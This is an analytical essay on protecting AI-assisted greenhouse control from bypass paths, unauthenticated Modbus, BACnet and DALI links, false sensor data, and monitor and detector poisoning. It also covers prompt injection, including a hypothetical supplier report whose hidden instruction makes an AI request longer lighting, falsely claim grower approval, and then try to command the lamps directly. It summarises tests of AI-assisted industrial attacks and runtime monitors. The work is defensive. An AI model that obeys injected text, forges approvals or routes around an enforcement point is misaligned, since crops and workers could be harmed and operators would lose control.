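protected = check on path 1 AND check on path 2 AND ... AND check on path n

A single unchecked path lets commands reach equipment without passing the gate, however good the checks on the other paths are. If a site has six paths, and each independently has a 95% chance of a working check, the chance that all six checks work is 0.95^6, or about 74%. About one such site in four would have at least one open path.

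Commands can be checked without a person approving each one. After the operator approves a setpoint of 25.5 °C, the PID loop may move a valve hundreds of times to hold that temperature. The equipment only needs to verify that each command came from the loop, and the loop's setpoint must come from someone authorized to set it.

Capra, Forbes and colleagues (2026) write in *Critical Infrastructure Under Attack* that isolation was a primary security model for OT for decades. Isolation puts one check at the edge of the network and trusts everything inside, including the forgotten laptop. They argue instead for zero trust ("Never trust, always verify"), which is close to complete mediation. They work for Booz Allen, a consultancy with a commercial interest in the subject, but their argument doesn't depend on that.

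### Seven paths to the same heater

The architecture of Vakhnovskyi's platform implies at least seven ways a command can reach the greenhouse's equipment, though Vakhnovskyi doesn't list them. This inventory assumes that the owner has put an approval gate between the AI and the equipment.

| Path | What it can change | Does the approval gate cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI service | Setpoints | Yes |
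| Control loops and automation rules | Valve positions, fan speeds, gains | No, they run on stored settings |
| Operator screen | Setpoints, recipes, rules | Only if the designer routes it through the gate |
| Remote dashboard and mobile app | Much the same, from anywhere | Only if the designer routes it through the gate |
| Vendor maintenance | Settings and the software itself | No |
| Field network | Anything the equipment accepts | No |
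| Manual controls | Valves, switches and breakers | No, and it shouldn't |

The second row is easy to overlook. Vakhnovskyi describes the edge controller's four autonomy levels as part of one AI module, and lists the gain-tuning network and the if-then automation rules separately. If the software follows that description, setting the AI to L1 doesn't stop either of them. A rule such as "if the room is above 26 °C, open the vents" would keep working, as the owner wants, but anyone who can edit the rule can move the vents without passing the gate.

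The operator screen needs a login and the same limits that apply to the AI. An operator could enter 25.5 °C and 52% humidity, which together make the air too dry. If the joint limit on vapour pressure deficit exists only inside the gate for AI proposals, the software will accept settings from an operator that it would refuse from the AI. An operator may have good reasons to exceed a limit, so a warning and a recorded override may work better on this screen than a refusal.

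The remote dashboard checks authority by giving each user a role. But its commands pass through the cloud and then the edge controller, which must be able to identify the user who sent each one. If the controller accepts everything that arrives over the cloud connection, one fault in the cloud software gives an outsider the rights of every user.

Vendors can have several maintenance paths into one site. With one edge controller for every 5 to 10 zones, a 30-zone site has three to six controllers, and the makers of its boilers, chillers and lights may each have their own connection. Vakhnovskyi reports that equipment from one supplier, TrolMaster, keeps a connection to the vendor's cloud open by default. TrolMaster is a competitor, so this claim is worth checking with TrolMaster. Another supplier in the same survey, Source.ag, sells an AI that reads from and writes to the greenhouse's existing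 control system. If a site that already has an AI adds a product like this, two AIs would write to the same heater, and the first one's approval gate would have no effect on the second.

Vakhnovskyi places the equipment interlock logic, limits and setpoints on the edge controller. The laptop's command goes directly to the air-conditioning unit over the field network and never passes through that controller, so it bypasses these protections as well as the gate. Any protections in the unit itself would still apply.

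Manual controls must stay outside the gate. Someone who smells burning must be able to switch off a pump without a password, and a technician needs the hand valve most when the software has failed. Locked cabinets and a sensor that records when somebody turns the valve are a reasonable substitute for approval.

The edge controller can detect many bypasses by reading the setpoint stored in the air-conditioning unit every minute and comparing it with the last approved value. If the unit holds 40 °C and the approved value is 24 °C, the command came by another path. This check detects a bypass only after the setpoint has changed, and it doesn't help if the intruder can also falsify the reading.

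### Why older field protocols accept any sender

Modbus was originally a protocol for devices on a serial cable. A basic command contains a device number, an operation such as "write", a location in the device's memory and a value. It has no field for a password or signature. This was tolerable when anyone who could touch the cable was already inside the plant. Engineers later carried the same commands over Ethernet, where the sender may be anywhere on the network, and the receiving device still could not distinguish an edge controller from a laptop.

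*Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* (Sain, Rosenstatter and colleagues, 2026) attributes the protocol's wide use to this same simplicity, which lets equipment from different makers work together.

Of the ten kinds of field connection in Vakhnovskyi's threat model, six have no authentication and three are plain electrical signals to which the idea doesn't apply. (The paper's text says at one point that none of the ten has authentication, which overlooks OPC UA.)

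| Connection | Authentication | What it carries on the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Modbus, serial and Ethernet (two entries) | None | Sensor readings, and commands to dehumidifiers and fertiliser pumps |
| BACnet/IP | None | Commands to heating and cooling units |
| DALI | None | Commands to lights |
| SDI-12 | None | Readings from sensors around the roots |
| I2C | None | Air-pressure readings inside a device |
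| 0–10 V signal | Not applicable | Lamp brightness and motor speed |
| 4–20 mA signal | Not applicable | Readings such as acidity and flow |
| Pulse or dry contact | Not applicable | Readings from flow meters |
| OPC UA | Certificates | Data between controllers |

Only five of the nine weak connections carry commands and can therefore be used to bypass the gate. Of these, BACnet/IP and Modbus over Ethernet deserve attention first, because any device on the same network can reach them. Reaching the other three generally requires access to the wiring or to a computer connected to it. The remaining four connections carry only readings in this design, so interfering with them misleads the controller but doesn't command the equipment.

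The table also leaves out the on/off signals that open the irrigation and carbon dioxide valves, although the paper describes them elsewhere. These are among the most dangerous connections on the site. In Vakhnovskyi's example, a system adds 50 cubic feet of carbon dioxide an hour to a sealed room of 10,000 cubic feet, enough to raise the concentration by 5,000 parts per million every hour. If the valve stayed open and no gas escaped, the room would pass the US workplace limit of 5,000 parts per million in about an hour. In about eight hours it would reach 40,000, the level that US authorities class as immediately dangerous to life or health. Workers can't smell carbon dioxide, and Vakhnovskyi warns that the alarms and emergency fans may depend on the same unauthenticated protocols as the normal controls. The room therefore needs a carbon dioxide alarm that works without the site's network.

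Secure versions of these protocols exist, but adoption is slow. The Modbus Organization published one in 2018, and Sain and colleagues describe its adoption as limited. The international standard that covers ordinary Modbus over Ethernet doesn't include it. Sain and colleagues also say that office computers last 3 to 5 years, while production machines last 10 to 15 years or longer. A machine installed in 2017 could therefore still accept unsigned commands in 2032.

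Some equipment will never get a fix. Vakhnovskyi mentions a BACnet router with a serious flaw that an attacker could use without logging in, and its maker will not repair it because the product is too old. The Dutch supplier Hoogendoorn stopped selling its main greenhouse computer in January 2026, and Vakhnovskyi expects the existing ones to run for another 15 to 20 years with fewer and fewer updates.

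Owners could disconnect such devices completely, but Sain and colleagues point out that this also removes the benefits of connecting them. An AI optimiser gives owners another reason to connect them, because it needs readings from all over the site and a way to send setpoints back. Connecting an old chiller to the AI may also expose the chiller to every other device on the network.

### Counts of exposed devices

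An unauthenticated device is most at risk when anyone on the internet can reach it. Vakhnovskyi gives three counts, from the scanning services Shodan and Censys:

- more than 18,700 BACnet devices, 60% of them in the United States
- more than 102,000 servers without authentication for MQTT, a messaging protocol for connected devices
- 179 Modbus devices across critical infrastructure sectors

These numbers are hard to use. The paper gives no date for the scans and cites only NIST's 2023 guide to OT security for them, which is a set of recommendations, not a scan. The counts cover all industries, so they don't show how many greenhouses are exposed. The Modbus figure covers only critical infrastructure and the other two apparently aren't restricted that way, so the smaller number doesn't mean Modbus is safer.

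A more recent figure counts targets instead of exposed devices. Attackers targeted more than 100 internet-exposed controllers in July 2026, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (Abdullahi, 2026) gives the same CISA figure but applies it to water systems, not controllers. Either way, it is a minimum for one sector in one country in one month, and it excludes exposed controllers that nobody attacked.

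For an individual owner, a national count is much less useful than a scan of the site's own internet addresses. Even a clean scan covers only one route, and it would have missed the forgotten laptop, which was inside the network.

### The attacks on US water systems

Many of those targets were in Minnesota. State officials said a cyberattack in late July 2026 targeted OT at more than 30 of the state's water systems, including Plymouth's (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). The federal government warned other water systems on 30 July (ABC13 Houston, 2026, *Feds issue warning to local water systems over increased cyberattacks*). US officials suspected Iranian groups, but the attribution was still uncertain a month later.

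CISA describes the targets as internet-exposed, so the first missing check was at the edge of the site, where nothing limited who could try to contact the controllers. Exposure alone doesn't show whether the controllers also lacked a login or whether the attackers got past one.

*AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the attackers affected water pressure in some towns, and that officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. Dirty water can seep into pipes when the pressure falls. TechRadar also reports changed passwords and reassigned network addresses, which can lock a utility's staff out of its controllers. The overall disruption appears to have been limited.

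US officials said some utilities kept operating by taking their systems offline and switching to manual mode (Lyngaas, 2026, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*). This is a strong argument for keeping manual controls outside the approval gate and for having staff who still know how to use them. A greenhouse that removed its hand valves when it installed an AI would not have this option.

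The attackers targeted ordinary programmable controllers, and no AI controller appears in these accounts. The attacks are therefore evidence about exposed equipment in general. An approval gate on an AI would not have affected commands sent directly to a pump's controller.

### Tests of AI-assisted attacks

Attackers have begun using AI to find and exploit weaknesses like these. In August 2026, the US National Security Agency and four other agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens industrial controllers in the United States. The agencies described the activity as reconnaissance and capability development.

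Three companies published tests that autumn, each measuring something different.

| Who ran it | What the AI had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forescout | Adapt a known attack from one controller model to another | It took hours and hundreds of dollars, and left the device unusable |
| Booz Allen | Reach and move equipment in an isolated laboratory | It met every objective in eight scenarios |
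| Frenos | Plan attacks on industrial systems, without carrying them out | Three of ten models succeeded in about 90% of attempts |

*Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) reports the Forescout result, which demonstrated the least control because the researchers ended up with a device that no longer worked. An owner can still lose a crop if a controller stops working in January, whether or not the intruder meant to break it.

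*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models in Booz Allen's laboratory went from a foothold at the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. At that speed, an operator who checks the alarms once an hour would probably learn of the intrusion after the equipment had moved.

The Frenos study was the largest, with 2,520 attempts to build a complete attack plan. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports that three other models the researchers also considered frontier succeeded in only 18% to 32% of attempts. Among models whose weights anyone can download, the best foreign one reached 36% and the best American one 5%. Frenos gave the models information about the targets that a real attacker might have to find. But it also used simple supporting software,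 and its co-founder thinks better tools could have raised the scores. The company didn't name the models, so nobody else can repeat the comparison.

All three are security companies, so they benefit when customers worry about attacks. None of the tests took place on a working plant with staff trying to stop the intruder. The results fit what staff at other security companies, which have the same commercial interest, told Sabin in August. They said that AI reduces the time, cost and expertise an attacker needs but leaves the underlying weaknesses largely unchanged. Attackers used to need the device itself, or long study of its manuals, to target it.

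The difficulty of working out what each device does was a large part of what protected a greenhouse. A site with 30 zones and 8 to 15 actuators in each has 240 to 450 devices, and an intruder who reached the network would once have struggled to tell a dehumidifier from a fertiliser pump. Where the equipment accepts commands from any sender, this may have been the hardest part of an attack, and AI is making it easier.

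## False data and hostile instructions inside the permitted level

A greenhouse can still receive commands that are properly authorised but wrong, even when every path around the approval gate is closed. If a carbon dioxide sensor reports 600 parts per million (ppm) when the room is at 3,000, the controller opens the gas valve. The autonomy level is correct, every message comes from an authenticated device, and the controller works as its designer intended. *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of AI systems that act in the physical world, describes the same pattern, in which a manipulated observation leads to a plausible plan that a sound controller carries out.

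Harm of this kind has three main causes, which leave different traces.

| Cause | What the AI does | What the operator sees | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| False sensor reading | Responds correctly to a wrong number | A believable reading | A valid command with a sensible reason |
| Hostile text read by a language model | Follows an instruction hidden in a document | A plausible proposal or a permitted change | A reason that the model wrote |
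| Slow corruption of the data that define "normal" | Raises no alert | A quiet screen | Weeks of readings marked as normal |

IOGRUCloud's log of L3 changes could therefore look normal, including the stated reason and confidence score. CISA advises owners to log an AI's inputs as well as its outputs. In a greenhouse, that means logging the sensor readings, any text the AI read and the model version, so that an investigator can work out what the AI was responding to.

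### A carbon dioxide sensor that reads low

Vakhnovskyi's threat model includes an attacker who falsifies carbon dioxide readings. Growers add the gas to sealed rooms to speed up growth, and the edge controller adds more when the reading is low. Vakhnovskyi estimates that the equipment for the attack costs about $30, though the intruder would also need access to the wiring. The threat was identified by analyzing the design, and the paper reports no test of the attack.

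If the target is 1,000 ppm and the false reading stays at 600, the valve stays open because the reading never reaches the target. In the sealed room from Vakhnovskyi's example, where the gas adds 5,000 ppm an hour, the concentration passes the workplace limit of 5,000 ppm in about 50 minutes.

Setting the AI to L1 would not help, because an ordinary control loop can do all of this without the AI. The AI's alerts could even mislead people. At L1 it tracks how long equipment takes to reach a setpoint, so it might report a weak gas injector, and the operator might send a technician into the room to check it. The instructions for that alert should tell staff to carry a hand-held carbon dioxide monitor.

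A second sensor limits the damage. The platform uses the median of a zone's sensors, which for two sensors is their average. If one falsely reports 600 ppm, the average reaches 1,000 when the other reports 1,400. Even a false reading of zero would push the room no higher than about 2,000 ppm. But Vakhnovskyi lists only one or two carbon dioxide sensors per zone, compared with two to four for temperature, and a zone with one sensor lacks this protection.

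The platform also excludes any reading more than 2.5 standard deviations from the other sensors' readings (a z-score above 2.5). This check may never exclude a reading in a small group of sensors. If the software calculates the average and standard deviation from the current readings, including the suspect one, two readings are always 0.71 standard deviations from their average, whether they differ by 10 ppm or 10,000. With four sensors the highest possible score is 1.5, and a score above 2.5 requires at least nine. Comparing each reading only with the others avoids this problem but requires at least three sensors. The paper doesn't specify the calculation, so an owner should test the check with a deliberately false value before relying on it.

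A simpler check is a fixed limit on how far two sensors can disagree. Each carbon dioxide sensor is accurate to 50 ppm, so two working sensors in well-mixed air should agree to within 100 ppm. When they don't, the controller can use the higher reading. If that reading is false, the controller adds too little carbon dioxide, which only slows the plants' growth. For temperature, neither the higher nor the lower reading is as safe a choice, because both heat and cold can damage the crop.

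The software can also compare the reading with the amount of gas it has released:

expected rise in ppm = gas added / room volume × 1,000,000

In the same room, ten minutes of gas should raise the concentration by about 830 ppm, minus whatever the plants absorb and the room leaks. If the reading has barely moved, the software should close the valve and raise an alarm. This check also works when both sensors are stuck at the same value, but not if an intruder fakes the expected rise.

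These checks are worth having even at a site that is never attacked. Vakhnovskyi reports that sensor drift, more than the control software, was the main reason control got worse across the company's greenhouses. The company added the median filter after the first year, when false alarms from drifting sensors had become the leading maintenance problem.

### Hostile text in ordinary documents

In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in text that a language model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its owner. The attacker doesn't need access to the model. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that help run computer networks, lists places where such instructions can appear: documents, web pages, tickets, logs, written procedures and the outputs of other tools. Some of these sources also make language models useful in buildings. Neubauer and colleagues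 describe models that combine information from equipment manuals, work orders and maintenance logs.

Hostile instructions in text can affect physical equipment. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) demonstrated this with a calendar invitation that led a commercial assistant to operate a home's boiler, lights and windows.

Suppose a language model at L3 reads a supplier's service report before choosing the night's settings, and an intruder has added an instruction to the report to keep zone 3 hot and dry. The model requests 26 °C and 50% humidity. Each value is within its own L3 limit, so the request goes through unless the authority envelope also limits the combination. At L2 the operator would receive the same request as a proposal, with the intruder's argument as the explanation. An operator who tends to trust the AI may well accept it.

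David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) why this is hard to prevent. Databases once had a similar weakness, which engineers fixed by making the software keep commands and data apart. A language model doesn't separate them. It receives the owner's instruction and the supplier's report as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore thinks developers may never be able to rule out prompt injection completely.

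Marking outside text as data makes an attack harder, but the model may still follow instructions in it. A stronger approach keeps the text away from the AI that controls the room. Another model could read the service report and fill in a form with a zone number, a device and a fault code from a fixed list. Ordinary software would check the form and pass it to the controlling AI, which would never receive the report's wording. The form could still contain false information, such as a fault code for a working sensor, so the software should check such claims as it would a doubtful reading.

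David C also recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's. For example, a supplier may suggest a new setpoint but not change one, so an AI that has read the supplier's report should only make proposals until it starts a new task without that text in its memory.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, assumes that the model cannot be trusted and puts the security rules in the system around it. This suggests a test of an authority envelope. If an intruder who controlled every value the AI is allowed to set could kill the crop before staff noticed, the envelope is too wide for a model that reads outside text.

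Refused commands may give an early warning of an attack, because an attacker often needs several attempts. The software should record them along with the accepted ones, as Joo and Kim's safety layer does. But refusals are a poor signal if the AI regularly exceeds its limits by accident. If the owner tells the AI its limits, there should be fewer accidental refusals, and the remaining ones would be more informative.

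Some owners can avoid hostile written instructions by using a model that reads no text. IOGRUCloud's gain-tuning network, for example, takes only seven numbers as input. Neubauer and colleagues conclude that current evidence supports language models mainly for interpreting information and organising work, and much less as autonomous controllers. An owner who limits a language model to those uses still has to watch for hostile text in its recommendations, but that text cannot control the equipment directly.

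### A baseline that moves with the fault

An anomaly detector compares current readings with a baseline, its record of normal operation. IOGRUCloud uses a rolling 14-day baseline. Vakhnovskyi warns that an intruder could shift it by introducing small false changes over several weeks, until the detector accepted abnormal conditions. A later humidity spike could then pass without an alert.

A simplified detector shows how this works. Suppose it raises an alert when humidity is more than 5 percentage points above its average for the previous 14 days, and humidity rises by half a point a day. The average trails the current value by about 7.5 days:

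gap = 7.5 days × 0.5 points a day = 3.75 points

The gap never reaches 5, so the detector raises no alert. After 60 days, humidity has risen from 55% to 85%, around the level above which Vakhnovskyi expects grey mould within two to three days. A detector with a fixed baseline of 55% would raise an alert just after day 10. Comparing humidity with the recipe would also reveal the rise here. The fixed baseline is more useful for measurements without a recipe value, such as a pump's power use or the time a room takes to cool.

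Vakhnovskyi did not test this attack, and experiments on other systems give mixed results. Kravchik (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tried to corrupt a detector that kept learning during operation. Like the one on the greenhouse platform, it was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal data and flags whatever it reproduces badly. The method worked for only a few kinds and sizes of attack, and the detector resisted all ten relevant attacks in a well-known set of water-treatment data. Later that year, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) reported more success, using gradual changes to make a detector accept specific attacks without much effect on the rest of its work. The researchers assumed that the intruder's false readings would enter the training data and that the intruder either knew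 when retraining took place or could repeat the attempt.

These experiments make slow corruption plausible, but it may be harder than the threat model suggests. However, conditions in a greenhouse normally vary more than those in a water plant, which makes an intruder's changes harder to notice.

Training data can also become corrupted all at once, for example when somebody labels a recording of an attack as normal operation. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested 11 detectors on the same water-treatment data. They added bad records amounting to 1–10% of the normal training data, or added noise to some of the normal records. They scored the detectors by F1, which falls with both false alarms and missed attacks and is 1 for a perfect detector. The results for five of the 11 follow.

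| Detector | F1 with clean data | Worst F1 with bad data | Attacks missed with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder that reads sequences | 0.88 | 0.44 | 20% |
| Local outlier factor (compares each record with similar ones) | 0.88 | 0.22 | 14% |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.87 | 0.57 | 20% |
| Principal component analysis (finds the main patterns) | 0.81 | 0.77 | 31% |
| Isolation forest (tests how easily a record separates from the rest) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 42% |

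The sequence-reading autoencoder fell to 0.44 with 1% bad data. An owner who chose a detector by its score on clean data could pick one of the most fragile. But the steadier detectors missed more attacks from the start, so running one alongside an autoencoder may be better than replacing the autoencoder. The study used one dataset and added whole attack records instead of slow drift, so it doesn't directly test Vakhnovskyi's scenario.

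The threat model recommends a fixed baseline recorded at commissioning, when engineers have just checked the equipment. The software should never retrain this baseline automatically. A baseline recorded in March would raise false alarms in July, so a site would probably need a separate one for each season and growth stage. A named person should check the sensors with hand-held instruments before approving any replacement baseline.

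Cameras can provide another check on the sensors by tracking the plants' height, leaf area and colour. If the sensors report ideal conditions while growth falls behind, the sensors may be wrong. This takes time, so it is much better suited to detecting slow corruption of sensor data than a carbon dioxide leak.

Baselines also need protection when sites share them. IOGRUCloud gives new greenhouses the baselines learned at established ones, so a corrupted baseline could hide faults at a new site from its first day. Vakhnovskyi notes that each greenhouse in a group of 5 to 30 has far more influence than one phone among millions. In a plain average of ten sites, one bad site has a tenth of the weight. A trimmed average is safer because it drops the most extreme values first, but according to Vakhnovskyi, no greenhouse platform uses such methods.

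### Gains that pass a stability check and still cause harm

False readings and hostile text can also corrupt a controller's gains. Vakhnovskyi describes an intruder who biases the readings slightly for days or weeks, so that the gain-tuning network learns settings close to instability. The room seems well controlled until someone opens a door or the lights come on, and then the temperature swings far enough to damage the crop. The setpoint on the operator's screen would be correct throughout, and staff could easily mistake the problem for ordinary drift in the model.

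Accepting new gains only if they keep the system stable is not enough protection, as Eslami and Yu showed in *Stable but Unsafe* (June 2026). A stable system returns to its target after a disturbance, but it may first move far from the target.

A system with two variables shows how. The first could be the room's distance from its target temperature, and the second a disturbance in the heating pipes. At each step, the system changes according to this matrix:

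[[0.9, 5], [0, 0.9]]

new first variable = 0.9 × first + 5 × second

new second variable = 0.9 × second

The standard check uses the matrix's eigenvalues, which show whether disturbances eventually grow or die away. The system is stable if every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in absolute value. Both are 0.9 here, so the gains pass. Now suppose the first variable starts at 0 and the second at 1. After k steps, the first variable is:

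5 × k × 0.9^(k − 1)

| Step | First variable |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 16.4 |
| 9 | 19.4 |
| 10 | 19.4 |
| 20 | 13.5 |
| 50 | 1.4 |

The disturbance shrinks by a tenth at every step, but it keeps adding to the first variable while it lasts. The effect peaks at 19.4 times the original disturbance. If the first variable is in degrees, a disturbance of 0.3 would push a 24 °C room to almost 30 °C before it recovered. With eigenvalues of 0.99, the system would still pass, and the peak would be about 185 times the original disturbance.

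Eslami and Yu found the same effect in a simulated vehicle with four variables. With the original gains, the largest eigenvalue was 0.854 and the peak amplification was 3.07. They tried 1,000 random sets of replacement gains and chose the most harmful set that passed the check. With those gains, the largest eigenvalue rose to 0.908, still below 1, but the peak amplification rose to 244.3. The peak came one second after the change, and a swing that large could carry a real vehicle out of its lane.

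A common type of monitor would have missed this. It compares sensor readings with predictions from a model of the equipment, and the model receives the same commands as the equipment. Bad gains change both the real motion and the predicted motion, so the readings still match the predictions.

The controller should therefore check the predicted peak as well as stability, and limit how far the gains may move:

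accept new gains = all eigenvalues below 1 in size AND peak amplification × largest expected disturbance ≤ permitted deviation AND change since last update ≤ step limit AND total change since commissioning ≤ range limit

With a peak of 19.4 and a permitted deviation of 2 °C, the example system could tolerate a disturbance of only about 0.1. If ordinary door openings cause larger disturbances, the software should reject the gains.

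The step limit, which caps each change, and the range limit, which caps the total change from the original gains, protect against different attacks. In the vehicle, the harmful replacement changed the gains by almost as much as their original overall size, so even a generous step limit would have blocked it. Eslami and Yu also simulated a slow drift, with one small change each second. Every update passed the stability check until the system became unstable after 138 seconds, when the gains had moved by about 27% of their original size. A step limit could have allowed each of those changes, but a range limit of 10% would have stopped the drift after about 51 updates.

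These limits also help when there is no good model of the room, because the peak calculation is only as accurate as the model it uses. Vakhnovskyi reports that the platform's standard tuning method gave poor initial gains for about a fifth of control loops, mainly large chilled-water systems that respond after a long delay. Predictions for such systems may also be poor. Eslami and Yu obtained their results from a simulation with linear equations and describe their detection methods as preliminary.

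A cryptographic signature lets the controller detect whether an intruder changed the gains on their way from the AI. It does not protect against false data or hostile text that has already corrupted the AI, because the AI then sends the harmful gains itself with a valid signature. The controller therefore has to judge the gains by their predicted effect, whoever sent them.

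## Enforcing levels and approvals outside the AI

A valid signature doesn't make an AI's command safe, so something other than the AI should decide which commands reach the equipment. In a safer design, the AI can only make requests. For each request, a separate program near the equipment, called the enforcement point, checks the sender's identity, the autonomy level, the authority envelope and any approval the level requires. Only the enforcement point holds the credentials that the equipment accepts.

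Two other parts cover what the enforcement point misses. Interlocks with their own sensors and wiring stop equipment before it injures someone or breaks. A fallback controller takes over when the AI fails.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a similar division for language-model agents. The model picks an action from a fixed list, and ordinary software allows or denies it. Persuasive text has no effect on that decision, because the software checks only the action, the sender and the permissions. This guarantees that every action is authorised, but a foolish change within the limits still goes through.

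*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement of this kind for hotel air conditioning. Learning programs forecast temperatures and recommend valve positions, but only one program, separate from them, can write to the building's control system. Fixed code limits each change to 10 percentage points of valve travel. The learned valve controller has so far run only in shadow mode, on 104 units, where the system logs its recommendations without acting on them, so nobody has yet tested the arrangement with the AI in control.

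Its promotion rule also looks too lenient for a greenhouse. The software can move a unit out of shadow mode after five hours if the predicted violation rate is below 40%, and demotes it if the measured rate reaches 60%. But writes also require the unit to be listed as live in a registry, so an owner could allow only named people to edit that registry.

*TwinGridShield* (2026), a design for AI agents on power grids, sets three conditions for its guarantee. Every request must pass through the monitor, the equipment must execute only what the monitor releases, and the monitor's model must predict the effects exactly. A greenhouse can't meet the third condition, because no greenhouse model is exact. The first condition can also fail. In Joo and Kim's air-handling plant, operators could also change setpoints through the supervisory software, outside the language models' checked path, and one recorded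 incident was a sweep of setpoint changes from outside the AI's server.

The enforcement point also needs protection from the computer that runs the AI. IOGRUCloud runs the AI and the control logic on one edge controller, and a second small computer would separate them. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) used two isolated virtual machines on a single chip to separate the AI from the control logic. In their first experiment, one virtual machine ran the neural network, and only the other could access the sensors and motor.

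### One permitted and one refused command

Suppose temperature control in zone 3 is at L3 and the recipe is 24 °C with 55% humidity. The AI requests 24.5 °C at the same humidity, and the enforcement point takes these steps:

1. It verifies the AI's certificate.
2. It looks up the level in its own records and finds L3.
3. It runs the permission test. The new temperature is within 2 °C of the recipe, the step is 0.5 °C, the last change was 40 minutes ago, and the daily total and sensors are fine. The vapour pressure deficit would rise from 1.34 to 1.38 kPa, within the joint limit of 0.10 kPa.
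4. It confirms that this change needs no approval at L3.
5. It writes 24.5 °C, reads the value back and completes the log.

The PID loop then warms the room, and the interlocks do nothing.

An hour later the AI reads a supplier's report that contains a hostile instruction. It then requests 14 hours of light a day instead of 12, with a note that the head grower has agreed. The certificate is valid and the level is still L3, but L3 forbids changes to day length and the enforcement point has no record of an approval. The enforcement point doesn't count the AI's note as approval, so it refuses the request. The lights stay on their 12-hour timer, and the operator receives an alert.

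The AI might then try to command the lamps directly. It wouldn't need credentials, because the lamps use DALI, which has no authentication. The site therefore needs a firewall that blocks every route from the AI's computer to the lighting controls.

### Interlocks

The enforcement point is still software, and an intruder may find a flaw in it, so protection for people should be simpler. In a room with added carbon dioxide, a separate gas sensor can operate a relay that cuts power to the gas valve and starts an exhaust fan. A spring closes the valve when the power goes off. The relay has no network connection, so no software can change the concentration at which it trips.

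Suppose it trips at 3,000 parts per million (ppm). In Vakhnovskyi's sealed room, the gas adds about 83 ppm a minute. Even if the valve jammed open and the fan failed, workers would have about 24 minutes to leave before the concentration reached the workplace limit of 5,000 ppm. A trip at 4,500 ppm would give them six minutes.

Greenhouses may not have this separation. The industry report ISA TR84.00.09 explains how to include cybersecurity in the design of safety systems, but Vakhnovskyi knows of no greenhouse supplier or operator that has adopted it.

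A setpoint limit restricts what a controller can request, while an interlock responds to the measured temperature or pressure, whatever the setpoint is. In a home-heating trial reported in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), fixed code refused any setpoint below 17 °C, whichever of two controllers chose it. That prevents a bad choice of setpoint, but the house will still get cold if the boiler breaks.

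Interlocks can cause damage as well. A false carbon dioxide trip only slows the plants' growth, but a false trip on the boiler in January could freeze them, so the crop needs a backup heater. A simple trip also can't detect a bad combination of temperature and humidity.

### Handing over before it is too late

Runtime assurance means monitoring an untrusted controller while it runs and intervening before it causes harm. A common form is the Simplex architecture, which has a high-performance controller, a simple trusted controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the trusted controller doesn't need to do everything the high-performance one does. In a greenhouse, it could be a PID loop that keeps the crop alive but doesn't optimize energy costs.

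The monitor must switch while the trusted controller can still recover:

keep the AI in control = the trusted controller can recover from every state the AI could reach before the next check

Nesti and colleagues tested this on a rod that a motor has to keep balanced upright. They combined the rod's and arm's angles and speeds into one number:

instability index = xᵀPx

Here x is the list of angles and speeds, and P is a matrix of weights calculated for the trusted controller. The index is 0 at perfect balance, and the trusted controller should be able to recover if the index is below 1. The monitor checked the index every 2 milliseconds, switched to the trusted controller at 1, and returned control to the neural network only below 0.1. This gap prevents rapid switching. The monitor also checked that the network was still sending fresh outputs, to detect a crash.

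Strictly speaking, the monitor should test the predicted next state, because one bad command could move the rod too far to recover. Nesti and colleagues skipped the prediction to save computing time. They considered their boundary cautious enough, and the problem never occurred in their experiments.

In a greenhouse the prediction can be simple:

switch when temperature + possible rise before the next check + rise after the takeover ≥ limit

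Suppose the limit is 32 °C, the room can warm by 0.2 °C a minute, and the monitor checks every five minutes. The room can then warm by 1 °C between checks. If the fans and vents slow the warming steadily to zero over 20 minutes, the room gains another 2 °C. The monitor therefore has to switch at 29 °C. Checking every minute would raise this to 29.8 °C.

Switching too early wastes the AI's savings. If the owner adds 2 °C of caution, the monitor switches at 27 °C, and an AI that lets the room reach 28 °C on hot afternoons would lose control on all of them. Suppose the fallback ends up running the greenhouse 40% of the time. With the energy savings Vakhnovskyi reported, and energy use spread evenly over time:

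| Fallback | Overall saving |
|---|---|
| Independent PID loops, which save nothing | 0.6 × 34% = about 20% |
| Nested loops with fixed gains, which save 22% | 0.6 × 34% + 0.4 × 22% = about 29% |

A better fallback makes caution cheaper, but it is also more complex and harder to verify.

How far ahead the monitor should predict depends on how accurate its model is. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested this with a robot that had to stay within 1 metre of a path while they injected faults into its main controller. In a simulation that matched the monitor's model, predicting 0.05 seconds ahead kept the robot within the limit in all 4,000 runs, but the real robot needed a much longer prediction time.

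| Look-ahead | Largest deviation of the real robot |
|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.68 m |

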